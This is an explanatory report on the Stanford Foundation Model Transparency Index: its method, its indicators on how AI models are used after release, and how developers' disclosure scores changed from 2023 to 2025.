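# Transparency indices and what AI developers disclose about downstream use

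## What a transparency index is and how Stanford's works

A transparency index is a scorecard of what organisations tell the public. Its makers break a vague quality into many small questions with checkable answers, then add up the answers so that readers can compare organisations. Social scientists have long worked this way. The United Nations, for example, ranks countries in its Human Development Index, and Ranking Digital Rights ranks technology companies. The best-known index for artificial intelligence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University. It began with Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and has since had two more editions. Some of its questions are about how much people use an AI model after its release, who those people are and what they use it for. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025),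 which announced the third edition, names the use of models as one of four topics on which the whole industry is opaque.

### From the developer to the hospital

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. Building one takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, far more than using one, so a few companies build the best-known models and thousands of others adopt them. The company that builds and releases a model is its developer (often called a "provider" in laws). A business or public body that builds the model into its own product or work is a deployer. Downstream use means everything people do with the model after release, through the developer's own products or somebody else's. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) gives examples for OpenAI's GPT-4: a tutor at Khan Academy,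 fraud detection at Stripe, and an internal chatbot at the bank Morgan Stanley.

Models reach users through distribution channels. One is an API, which lets another company's software send queries to the model and receive answers. Another is a website where people can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

Take an invented but ordinary chain. A developer licenses its model to a cloud platform. A software company rents the model there and builds a tool that drafts discharge letters, and a hospital buys the tool. Contracts vary, but the view from each position is roughly this:

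| Party | Can normally see | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Totals that the platform passes on, such as fees or query volume | The software company's customers; the text of queries |
| Cloud platform | The software company's account and how much it uses; the text only if the contract allows | The hospital, unless the text gives it away |
| Software company | Its customers, and the queries and answers that pass through its tool | What doctors do with the letters |
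| Hospital | Which staff use the tool, for which patients, and the errors they catch | Often, which model sits underneath |

The party that knows most about the consequences is thus the furthest from the developer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the index's second edition, states that developers mostly do not know how deployers and their customers use a model unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its customer, and tells the developer.

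Through other routes, the developer can learn more or less about how its model is used. If the software company buys access from the developer's own API, the developer handles the queries itself, although it still has no direct relationship with the hospital. If people type into the developer's own chat app, no other company stands in between. If the software company downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, the developer may receive no information about use. A developer that uses several routes may therefore know a great deal about one group of users and almost nothing about another. When such a company publishes no figures, readers can't tell from that alone whether it lacks them or is withholding them.

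### Open weights and public information

Stanford HAI distinguishes between "open" and "transparent", which people often use interchangeably. It calls a model open if its weights are publicly available, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Anyone can download an open model and study its behaviour, but the weights contain no record of who else has downloaded it or why.

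Openness can reduce transparency about downstream use, because a developer that releases its model's weights loses much of its ability to monitor how the model is used. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, but argued that an open developer can still be fully transparent by stating clearly what it does and does not monitor, and that distribution channels could send usage information back to developers. The index does not cover attempts to explain why a model gave a particular answer, which researchers also call "transparency."

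### Why outsiders want to know

One reason to disclose how models are used downstream is accountability. Developers publish acceptable use policies, which set out who may use a model and for what, but outsiders can't tell whether these rules have any effect without information on actual use. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments and civil society groups can hardly press a company to deploy its model responsibly if they know nothing about the effects of deployment.

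Outsiders also need the information to find harms. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point to the threat report that the developer Anthropic published in September 2026. Its cases of misuse include a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Other developers, security teams and governments that read about this case can look for the same pattern. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a body that publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have a professional stake in such reporting.) But a company chooses which cases to describe, and readers need totals to judge how common misuse is.

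Competition regulators have a related problem, because they can't tell from a list of models how concentrated a market is. They also need some measure of use or sales. In 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted 160 foundation models from more than 50 organisations, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, it also found that a small number of developers controlled most of the market.

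Data on downstream use would also show how far society relies on a given model. If a hundred hospitals draft letters with tools built on one model, a fault in that model or its sudden withdrawal would affect all of them at once, and a health ministry would want to know beforehand. Environmental accounting needs usage data too. Some companies publish the footprint of an average query, but Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that nobody can work out the cumulative footprint without knowing total usage.

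Disclosure is not good in itself, and the index's founders list the standard objections: a company may publish a lot to deflect harder questions, tailor its documents to the scorecard, or expose trade secrets and people's private information. Privacy concerns seem especially strong for usage data (the records of queries, users or customers that a developer gets from a distribution channel), because many of those records are things people typed in confidence. The index's questions on use mostly call for totals, names of products and customers, and anonymised categories, and none requires a company to publish private conversations.

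### How the team makes the index

The team first writes 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions worth one point each if the company's disclosure meets a stated standard. For the first edition, the team drew them from research literature and public debate, with help from outside researchers, and it kept all 100 for the second. In the third edition, 55 indicators are new, 36 adapt older ones and 9 are unchanged. The team tightened several because companies had earned points under earlier wordings for useless disclosures, such as the statement that a language model can generate text.

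In 2023, the team chose ten companies for their influence and variety. For the later editions, it asked developers to take part, and 14 of the 19 it approached in 2024 agreed, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team then added six companies it thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

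The index scores each company on its documentation of one flagship model, even if the company offers many. The flagship is chosen based on the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. For the 2025 edition, participating companies named their flagships as of May that year, so OpenAI's entry covers o3 and Google's covers Gemini 2.5.

The index has gathered information differently in each edition. In 2023 the researchers searched for information that the companies themselves had made public by 15 September. In 2024 they had each company write a transparency report addressing all 100 indicators. Bommasani and colleagues explained that a search can miss information, that deciding whether a web page bears on an indicator often takes judgement, and that searching is expensive. The switch also changed what a score measures, because a company can disclose information for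 the first time in its report, whereas a search finds only what is already public.

The 2025 edition mixes the two methods. Seven companies wrote their own reports within four weeks, with up to two more weeks on request. The team wrote the other six from websites, technical papers, code repositories and regulatory filings. It also had an AI agent search the same kinds of source, and Wan and colleagues compared the results. For each company, the agent found information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information that people had found on 8. People checked what the agent found, and some of it was irrelevant. Most of its useful additions concerned the downstream part of the index, where information is scattered across many pages. For the same reason, the 2023 search, which people did without an agent, may well have missed some published information about use.

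Two team members then independently score every indicator 0 or 1 and settle any disagreement by discussion. To earn the point, the company has to state the information explicitly or point to where it is; a vague answer scores 0. Since 2025, a company can also earn the point on some indicators by stating that it does not have the information and naming the party it depends on for it. In the hospital chain, the developer could say that only the cloud platform holds the figures.

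| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Scores given | Agreement between the two scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 1,000 | 85.2% |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 1,400 | 85.3% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies; the index team for the other 6 | 1,300 | 89.4% |

With only two possible scores, two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). For 2023 the team reported κ = 0.67, which with *p* = 0.852 implies chance agreement of about 55%. The scorers' agreement was therefore about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That is respectable and suggests that the standards are fairly clear. It doesn't prove that a given point was deserved, since both scorers belong to the same team and read the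 same documents.

The companies then see their draft scores and may object. In 2023 all ten replied and eight contested particular scores, but those eight gained only 1.25 points each on average. By 2025 this stage had become a long exchange of emails and meetings in which companies could add to their disclosures, and the average gain was 9.71 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into the exchange. Finally, the team sends each company its finished report to check, then publishes the reports and scores.

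### How points become scores

The index groups related indicators into subdomains, and subdomains into three domains: upstream (the data, labour and computing that go into a model), model (its properties, risks and release) and downstream (its use, and the rules and monitoring around that use). In the 2025 edition, these domains have 34, 30 and 36 indicators respectively. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies, for a total out of 100. Its score in a subdomain is the percentage of that subdomain's points it earns. The Usage Data subdomain has five indicators, so a company that satisfies two of them scores 40%. Two points in the Impact subdomain, which has seven indicators, give a score of 29%.

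Every indicator counts the same toward the total. Usage Data and Impact together carry 12 points, as many as the single subdomain on how a developer acquires its training data. A company could miss all 12 and still score 88, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean that it discloses much about use.

Yes-or-no scoring also hides near misses. A developer that publishes a rough figure can get the same zero as one that publishes nothing. The team chose this method because a sharp line leaves less room for subjective judgement. Since 2024, the reports have shown where a company disclosed something useful that fell short of the standard, so on a question like downstream use the written answers are often more informative than the score.

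### Who runs it

The index comes from researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its Institute for Human-Centered AI, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Alexander Wan, the lead author of the 2025 paper, is at Berkeley. An advisory board comments on the index's design, scoring and presentation. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the board's members as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the legal scholar Daniel Ho, the political philosopher Danielle Allen, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

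Wan and colleagues declare their conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, a main author on all three editions, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then, that Klyman had no part in the project afterwards, and that Rishi Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions. Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024, and Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011–12, consulted for Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI, which the index does not score. The other four authors report no ties to the companies assessed, though Bommasani helped write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which several of those companies have signed.

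The two Stanford centres also have industry partnerships, including with Google and IBM, both of which the index scores. The team says these partnerships did not affect the results. The 2025 search agent ran on Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was one of the six companies the agent covered. The agent only collected material, and people did the scoring. Readers can judge the team's fairness by checking the published reports against the stated standard for each indicator.

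## The questions the Stanford index asks about downstream use

The index team used the same questions about downstream use in 2023 and 2024, then replaced most of them for 2025. The two sets differ in the information they cover and in what a company may say when it doesn't know the answer, so the same score can mean different things in different years.

### The original questions

Most of the early questions about use were in the Impact subdomain, which then had seven indicators. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first edition's paper, gives a rule for awarding each point.

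| Indicator | What the company had to disclose | What was enough for the point |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring mechanism | How it tracks use on each distribution channel | A specific procedure, or a statement that it does not monitor the channel |
| Downstream applications | How many applications depend on the model | A meaningful estimate, with some account of what "depend" means |
| Affected market sectors | The fraction of applications in each part of the economy | A meaningful summary, even if vague or incomplete |
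| Affected individuals | How many people the model affects, chiefly potential users of applications | A meaningful estimate, with a clear account of what "affected" means |
| Usage reports | Statistics on the model's impact on users, such as the main categories of harm | A meaningful summary, even if vague or incomplete |
| Geographic statistics | Use by country | Meaningful figures, even if vague or incomplete |
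| Redress mechanism | How users can obtain redress for harm | Any mechanism, or a statement that there is none |

The rules required little precision. A developer that wrote "about a third of the applications we know of are in finance, and most of the rest are in retail" would probably have earned the point for market sectors.

But the questions were very broad, and several covered all downstream use, including use through other companies' products. In the hospital example, the developer would have had to count the tool that drafts discharge letters as an application, assign it to health care and estimate how many people it affects, even though nobody in the chain had to tell the developer that the tool existed. The team narrowed the task somewhat by judging each company's downstream disclosures on one main distribution channel. For OpenAI this was the API rather than ChatGPT, and for Meta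 it was Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure.

Five more indicators dealt with the usage policy, which the team now calls the acceptable use policy. A company earned one point for clearly describing who may and may not use the model, and another for listing at least two of three kinds of use: permitted, prohibited, and restricted (uses that need extra scrutiny, such as a separate contract). It earned a third for explaining most of how it identifies users and uses that break the rules, and what it then does about them; a line reserving the right to close accounts was not enough. The other two points were for saying whether it tells users why it has penalised them, and for having a way to appeal.

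A company could also earn the enforcement point by stating that it does not enforce its policy, and the justification point by stating that it gives users no reasons. This is because the index measures disclosure, and it is useful for customers to know that nobody enforces the rules. The appeals indicator scored conduct as well as disclosure, because only a company with an appeals mechanism could earn the point.

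### The 2025 questions

The 2025 index groups these topics under Usage Data (five indicators), Impact (seven) and Acceptable Use Policy (five). The questions about use changed more than most. Of the twelve indicators in Usage Data and Impact, only those on geographic statistics and on the developer's own products carry over from earlier editions.

The exact scoring rules appear in the company transparency reports. IBM's report, for example, lists every question with the rule for awarding the point and an invented disclosure that would earn it. The table below condenses the 17 rules. A product is "internal" if the developer built it, even if the public uses it, and "external" if someone else did, so ChatGPT is internal to OpenAI.

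| Subdomain | Indicator | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Usage Data | Distribution channels with usage data | The top five channels that supply the developer with usage data, and the measure behind the ranking |
| | Amount of usage | Queries per month on each of the top five channels |
| | Classification of usage data | A representative, anonymised dataset that sorts queries into categories, open to all or only to researchers |
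| | Data retention and deletion policy | Rules on how long the developer keeps data and how it removes data from training on request |
| | Geographic statistics | Use by country, even if vague or incomplete |
| Impact | Internal products and services | The top five, and the measure behind the ranking |
| | External products and services | The top five, and the measure behind the ranking |
| | Users of internal products and services | Monthly active users of each of the top five, to one significant figure |
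| | Consumer/enterprise usage | The percentage split by queries or revenue, to two significant figures |
| | Enterprise users | The top five business customers by queries or revenue |
| | Government use | The five largest government contracts by value |
| | Benefits assessment | Any figure for the benefits, or potential benefits, of deploying the model |
| Acceptable Use Policy | Permitted and prohibited users | Who may use the model on the top five channels, or a statement that there are no restrictions |
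| | Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | A rough description of at least two of the three, or a statement that there are no restrictions |
| | Enforcement process | How the developer detects, reviews and responds to violations, or a statement that it uses no such methods |
| | Enforcement frequency | Counts of violations or of actions taken, or a statement that it does not enforce the policy |
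| | Regional policy variations | Differences between regions, with examples, or a statement that there are none |

The old Impact questions were about the model's effects on society: how many people it affected, in which sectors, and what harm it did. The new ones are mostly about the largest products, customers and contracts. Wan and colleagues explain that companies had disclosed nothing on several topics. Partly because of conversations with the companies, the team decided to ask only for the biggest items and to be lenient about how companies ranked them.

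A company can answer many of the new questions from its sales records, which show which customers pay the most. Outsiders can also check a named customer or contract, whereas they could hardly check an estimate of "affected individuals" when each company defined the term itself.

The drawback is that readers learn little about the other customers from five names. If a developer has 10,000 business customers and the five largest bring in 20% of its revenue, it can earn the point for enterprise users while readers learn nothing about the customers who bring in the other 80%. A customer's size is also a poor guide to risk. The company selling the discharge-letter tool may be one of the developer's smaller customers, in which case perhaps only the dataset of query categories would show that hospitals were using the model.

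The redesign also moved the Impact subdomain away from harm. The old usage reports could cover categories of harm, and the redress indicator was entirely about harm. The new subdomain includes a question about benefits but none about harm. Elsewhere in the index, a new indicator on misuse incidents covers how people can report an incident, how fast the company responds, and when it discloses the results. But a company can earn that point with a policy, without describing any incident.

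In the acceptable use policy subdomain, the team dropped the questions on justification and appeals and added questions on enforcement statistics and regional differences. It took the idea of asking for enforcement statistics partly from social media companies, which publish counts of the posts and accounts they remove. The public can use a developer's statistics to see whether its policy has any effect, but customers who lose access can no longer learn from the index whether the company hears appeals. The change seems worthwhile for researchers studying downstream use, because violation counts, unlike an appeals form, are evidence of what people do with a model.

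### How one indicator works

For the indicator "Amount of usage", a company first has to identify the distribution channels whose usage data it can use for its own purposes, such as analytics or training. It must then answer the question "For each of the top-5 distribution channels, how much usage is there?" with the number of queries over a month, to one significant figure. The sample answer gives 50 million queries for channel A and 10 million each for channels B and C.

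Because the figures are rounded to one significant figure, a reported 50 million can be anything from 45 to 55 million, and a reported 10 million anything from 9.5 to 15 million. The total in the model answer, nominally 70 million, therefore lies between 64 and 85 million. Channel A's share of it is smallest when A is at the bottom of its range and the others are at the top, which gives 45 / (45 + 15 + 15) = 60%. The share is largest in the opposite case, at 55 / (55 + 9.5 + 9.5), or about 74%.

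These rough numbers are still useful. A competition regulator could tell if one channel carries most of the traffic, and a researcher could multiply the total by the energy an average query uses. Rivals would not learn the company's growth last month unless it changed the leading digit. Such a figure seems unlikely to give away a commercial secret, at least for a company that already publishes its number of users.

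Counting queries has weaknesses, though. A one-line question counts the same as a request to analyse a long contract. A software agent may send hundreds of queries to finish one task, so a developer's query count could double without it gaining any users. The unit also doesn't suit websites that distribute model weights, because they can count downloads but not queries. A million downloads might lead to very little use or a great deal, and the developer may have no way to find out.

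### Credit for not having the information

To address this problem, the team introduced credit in 2025 for a no-access answer, in which a company says it lacks the information and names the party it depends on. Wan and colleagues also generally award the point if a contract forbids disclosure, as long as the company is clear about that obligation.

The written rules for individual indicators are less consistent. Of the twelve in Usage Data and Impact, only those for external products and enterprise users mention a no-access answer, and neither requires the company to name anybody. The rule for government use lets a company omit contracts whose existence it has agreed to keep secret. In practice, the scorers went further than the written rules, as their decisions on IBM show.

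| Indicator | Credit for no access in the written rule | Decision on IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution channels with usage data | No | Point |
| Amount of usage | No | Point |
| Classification of usage data | No | Point |
| Geographic statistics | No | No point |
| External products and services | Yes | Point |
| Users of internal products and services | No | Point |
| Enterprise users | Yes | No point |
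| Government use | Only for secret contracts | Point, because customers had not consented to disclosure |

The two refusals suggest that a no-access answer should fail if the company could work out the information from its own records. On enterprise users, IBM gave the kind of statement that the written rule accepts, but the scorers noted that it could identify its largest customers by other means, such as revenue. On geographic statistics, they objected that IBM had disclosed nothing about use outside its customers' own premises. This principle is sensible, but the scorers did not apply it consistently, because they gave the point for the amount of usage even though IBM owns the platform in question.

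A company gets no credit for admitting that it withholds information. IBM scored 0 on enforcement frequency because it said that it does not publish the statistics. Under the written scoring rule, it would have earned the point if it had said that it does not enforce its policy at all.

The main argument for accepting no-access answers is that they distinguish developers that lack usage data from those that withhold it. Without them, a developer whose cloud partner holds all the records gets the same zero as one that monitors its usage daily but doesn't disclose it. If the answer names the party with the data, a regulator knows whom to ask. The answer puts the company on record, so a usage figure in a later investor presentation could contradict it. Giving credit for these answers also spares companies from having to collect data about their customers just to report it.

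A point no longer means that the public has learned anything about use. If scorers treat other companies as they treated IBM, a developer can earn three of the five Usage Data points by saying that it has no data, and a fourth for its retention policy, which concerns privacy. It would then score 80% without publishing any figures on how much people use its model or for what, though many readers would assume from the score that it had published them.

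A company that runs both a model and a cloud platform can also choose not to know about downstream use, by writing terms that keep the platform's records away from the people who build the model. Privacy may be a good reason to withhold the text of queries from them, but there is much less reason to withhold monthly totals, which a platform that charges by the query has to count anyway. The exception for contracts is even harder to justify, because it covers information that the company has but has promised somebody not to share. The team could have kept the useful part of the rule by recording no-access answers in a separate category instead of awarding points for them.

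### The objection on behalf of open models

Under the 2023 rules, a company that didn't know an answer usually lost the point, and critics said this was unfair to developers who give their models away. In the month the index first appeared, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index confuses models with hosted services. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, also published the critique on its blog.

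On this view, researchers make a model once, describe it in a paper and release it under a licence, while a hosted service is run continuously by one company under its terms of service. Questions about banning users, explaining bans and hearing appeals make sense for a hosted service but little sense for a file that anyone can download, since there is no account to close.

The main example was BLOOMZ, an open language model from the research collaboration BigScience. The index team scored it under Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. EleutherAI argued that Hugging Face had no way of knowing what fraction of applications belonged to each market sector or how many people the model affected. Secretly monitoring users to find out would have been a serious breach of trust, and technically difficult if not impossible. The critics counted more than ten questions that could not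 sensibly apply to BLOOMZ or to any other research model with a permissive licence. They declared an interest, since they had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that had.

In correspondence quoted in the critique, the index team replied that it awards points to developers for disclosing that they do "not store or sell user data". This fits the 2023 paper's argument that an open developer can be fully transparent by stating what it does and does not monitor. EleutherAI answered that nobody should lose points for failing to foresee and disclaim every practice a critic might ask about.

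The rules of the time only partly support the team. A developer that observed nothing could earn two of the seven Impact points by saying that it had no monitoring and no redress mechanism. The other five points required an estimate or a summary, and they included both of EleutherAI's examples, market sectors and affected individuals. The critics were right about those questions, because an honest statement that nobody could know the number would have scored 0.

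Their claim that the index as a whole was biased against open models was weaker. Bommasani and colleagues report that open developers averaged 49% on the downstream indicators in 2023 and closed developers 43%. These averages don't show that the questions about use were fair to open developers, because they cover all 35 downstream indicators, some of which favour open releases. One was for a deprecation policy, which sets out what happens when a developer retires a model. A developer that had released its weights could earn the point without such a policy, since people can keep a model they have downloaded. The comparison also included only three open developers, against seven closed ones.

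The 2025 rules address much of the objection. An open developer that cannot see who uses its model can now say so and have a fair chance of earning the point. EleutherAI had similarly complained that a developer who rents computers may not know how much electricity they use. Wan and colleagues use the same example to explain why they introduced the credit, though they attribute the change to conversations with companies.

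The objection is also weaker for the companies scored in 2025. Wan and colleagues classify all five open-weight developers (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) as also running their own mobile app or API. According to Partnership on AI, providers that host their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising privacy. Such a company can say it doesn't know how people use the models they download, but that doesn't explain a failure to disclose how they use its own app. The objection is much stronger for a research group that only publishes weights, but the team does not score academic or non-profit developers.

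EleutherAI also complained that the index was a "mostly pay-to-win game", in which companies can gain points by paying staff to write documents, without changing anything they do. This complaint has become more pressing since 2023, because under the 2025 rules one sentence admitting ignorance can earn as many points as a year of usage statistics. An open-weight developer that knows little about who runs its models can collect the points if it has staff to fill in the report, but gets zero if it says nothing.

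## What the scores show from 2023 to 2025

In every edition of the Stanford index, companies have disclosed much more about the rules they set for users than about what users do. The table gives the averages, but the questions changed in 2025, so the last column is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total score (out of 100) | 37 | 58 | 41 |
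| Highest total score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Impact | 11% | 15% | 29% |
| Usage policy (Acceptable Use Policy since 2025) | 44% | 76% | 69% |
| Usage Data | No such subdomain | No such subdomain | 25% |

### The 2023 and 2024 editions

In 2023 the ten companies earned about 8 of the 70 points available for Impact. Bommasani and colleagues reported that none of them disclosed significant information about how many people used its flagship model, which market sectors it affected or how users could seek redress for harm. In 2024 fourteen companies earned 15 of 98 points, and none earned more than two of its seven possible points. Of the index's 23 subdomains, only access to training data scored lower.

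No company in 2024 earned the points for affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geographic statistics. At least one company scored on each of the other 96 indicators in the index. The 15 Impact points therefore all came from three indicators, which covered monitoring, redress and the number of applications that depend on the model. Only the application count was certain to give the public information about use, because a company could earn the points for monitoring and redress by stating that it had none.

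By contrast, the average score for usage policies rose from 44% in 2023 to either 57% or 76% in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues give 57% in the text of their 2024 paper, but the company scores in the same paper add up to 53 of 70 points, or 76%. The higher figure is probably right, because subtracting each returning company's reported gain from its 2024 score gives a 2023 average of about 43%, close to the published 44%.

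The index scored eight companies in both years. In seven months, their combined score rose from 17 to 33 out of 40 points on usage policy, which covers how they explain their rules, and from 6 to 9 out of 56 on Impact, which covers the effects of their models.

### The 2025 scores on use

The 2025 index has six larger downstream subdomains, including those on use and on the acceptable use policy. Post-deployment Monitoring covers topics such as how outsiders can report flaws and misuse. Model Behavior Policy covers what the model itself may do. Downstream Mitigations covers safeguards in products and guidance for other companies that build on the model.

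| Subdomain | Points earned by the 13 companies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Usage Data | 16 of 65 | 25% |
| Impact | 26 of 91 | 29% |
| Post-deployment Monitoring | 39 of 91 | 43% |
| Model Behavior Policy | 35 of 52 | 67% |
| Acceptable Use Policy | 45 of 65 | 69% |
| Downstream Mitigations | 49 of 65 | 75% |

The averages for Usage Data and Impact don't show how widely companies' scores vary. Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, is the only one with all five points on Usage Data, and six companies have none.

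| Company | Usage Data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Total (of 100) | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4 | 6 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 5 | 6 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 5 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 31 | Company |
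| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 1 | 2 | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 14 | Index team |

Wan and colleagues' December 2025 preprint gives two different totals for Anthropic (43 and 46) and two for Meta (28 and 31). The table uses 46 and 31 because only that pair fits the published mean. With those values, the thirteen totals add up to 529, for a mean of 40.69. They also fit the changes since 2024 that the paper lists.

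IBM and Writer earned 9 of the 16 points awarded for Usage Data and 12 of the 26 awarded for Impact. The other companies together earned 7 of 55 possible points (13%) in Usage Data and 14 of 77 (18%) in Impact. These points were also concentrated, with Anthropic earning three of the seven in Usage Data and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, earning five of the 14 in Impact. The median company earned one point in each subdomain.

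Companies also earned some of their points without disclosing much about use. IBM earned its four Usage Data points by answering that it had no access to the data and by disclosing its retention policy. OpenAI's only point in the subdomain was also for its retention policy, so it earned none on the four questions about use itself. Anthropic earned three of those four points but failed on retention because it left unclear what a deletion request means for training data. Excluding IBM and Writer, companies earned at most 6 of the 44 points available for the four questions. According to Wan and colleagues, no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

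### Why "downstream" is the best-scoring domain

Of the three domains, companies scored highest on the downstream one in 2025, averaging 17.8 of 36 points, or 49%. They averaged 46% on the model domain and 27% on the upstream domain.

The downstream domain has the highest score despite low scores on its questions about use. Usage Data and Impact make up a third of its indicators, and companies earned 27% of those points, compared with about 61% on the other 24 indicators. More than half of all downstream points came from the subdomains on model behaviour, acceptable use and mitigations, where a company can score well by publishing rules and guidance. Every company earned two of those points, one for describing who may use the model and one for describing what they may use it for.

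xAI shows how this works at the bottom of the table. It earned 8 of its 14 points in those three subdomains and none for Usage Data or Impact. Amazon and Google have full marks for mitigations and four of five points for their acceptable use policies, yet Amazon has no Impact points and Google has no Usage Data points.

Companies have good reasons to publish such documents whether or not anyone scores them. An acceptable use policy or a set of terms gives customers clear rules and helps the company in a legal dispute. Guidance for other developers makes the model easier to build on, and so easier to sell. Publishing a count of monthly queries has none of these benefits and shows competitors how much the model is used.

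Wan and colleagues note that, outside the acceptable use policy, scores in nearly all the downstream subdomains range from 0% to 100%. They conclude that companies differ because some choose to disclose and others don't, rather than because anything prevents them. This is convincing for things like a policy on reporting misuse, which any company could write. It is much less convincing for Usage Data, because the highest scorers, IBM and Writer, both told the index team that they lack information from deployers. IBM's 80% therefore can't show that a company in its position is able to publish usage figures. Anthropic's three points are better evidence, since it has published analyses of how people use its model Claude.

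### How far the editions can be compared

The mean score fell by 17 points in 2025, which Stanford HAI announced as a decline in transparency. But the index team had also changed the questions, the list of companies and, for some companies, who wrote the report. Averages for smaller groups of companies remove the effects of two of those changes.

| Companies compared | Mean 2024 | Mean 2025 | Change |
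|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Those seven without IBM and Writer | 54.4 | 42.4 | −12.0 |

About two thirds of the fall in the average score disappears when only companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 are compared. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6, including the top scorer, the BigCode project with Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

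Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Excluding them hardly changes the mean. Mistral's score dropped by 37 points, the most of any company. The change in authorship may be one reason, but another may be that its flagship model had open weights in 2024 and was closed in 2025.

The small average change for the remaining seven combines two large gains with five losses. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29, OpenAI by 14, AI21 Labs by 9, Google by 6 and Amazon by 2. Most returning companies scored lower, as the headline implies, but a typical loss was well under 17 points.

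Harder questions could account for some of these losses even if a company disclosed as much as before. The nine unchanged indicators avoid this problem. Wan and colleagues use them to look for companies that stopped disclosing something, and they give examples instead of a total. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) but not in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power but no longer named any provider. Both companies did disclose less on these indicators, but neither example concerns downstream use.

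The change most closely related to downstream use is in what OpenAI disclosed about enforcing its rules, though the wording of the indicator also changed. In 2024, the company pointed to an account of its automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings and bans. In 2025, the corresponding document for its o3 model had little more than a line about refusing some requests for images. OpenAI may well enforce its rules as it did before, but it wrote its own 2025 report and could have said so there.

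Among the questions on use, geographic statistics is the best to follow over time, because the standard for earning the point has stayed the same. No company met it in 2024. Writer must have met it in 2025, since it earned every point in the subdomain, and at most four others could have, given the company scores.

Six companies have scores in all three editions of the index. The next table shows their total scores and their Impact points, which are out of seven in each edition.

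| Company | Total 2023 | Total 2024 | Total 2025 | Impact 2023 | Impact 2024 | Impact 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Total scores fluctuate. Meta and OpenAI had the highest totals in this group in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. But their Impact scores have not changed, and neither has Amazon's, even though the 2025 questions were easier to answer. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, these three companies' Impact scores should have risen at least a little.

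The rise in the Impact average from 15% to 29% also came from very few companies. AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer together went from 3 Impact points in 2024 to 17 in 2025. The other six returning companies together went from 6 points to 7, out of a possible 42.

The nine returning companies earned 33 of 45 points on acceptable use policies in both years. The average for all companies fell from 76% to 69% only because the list of companies changed.

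### Which companies disclose more about use

Wan and colleagues compare companies grouped by business model, region and who wrote the report. IBM and Writer strongly affect the averages on the questions about use, so the table also gives the averages without them, in brackets.

| Group | Mean total | Usage Data | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-focused (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer) | 68.0 | 55% (20%) | 61% (36%) |
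| Both markets (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI) | 30.3 | 11% | 12% |
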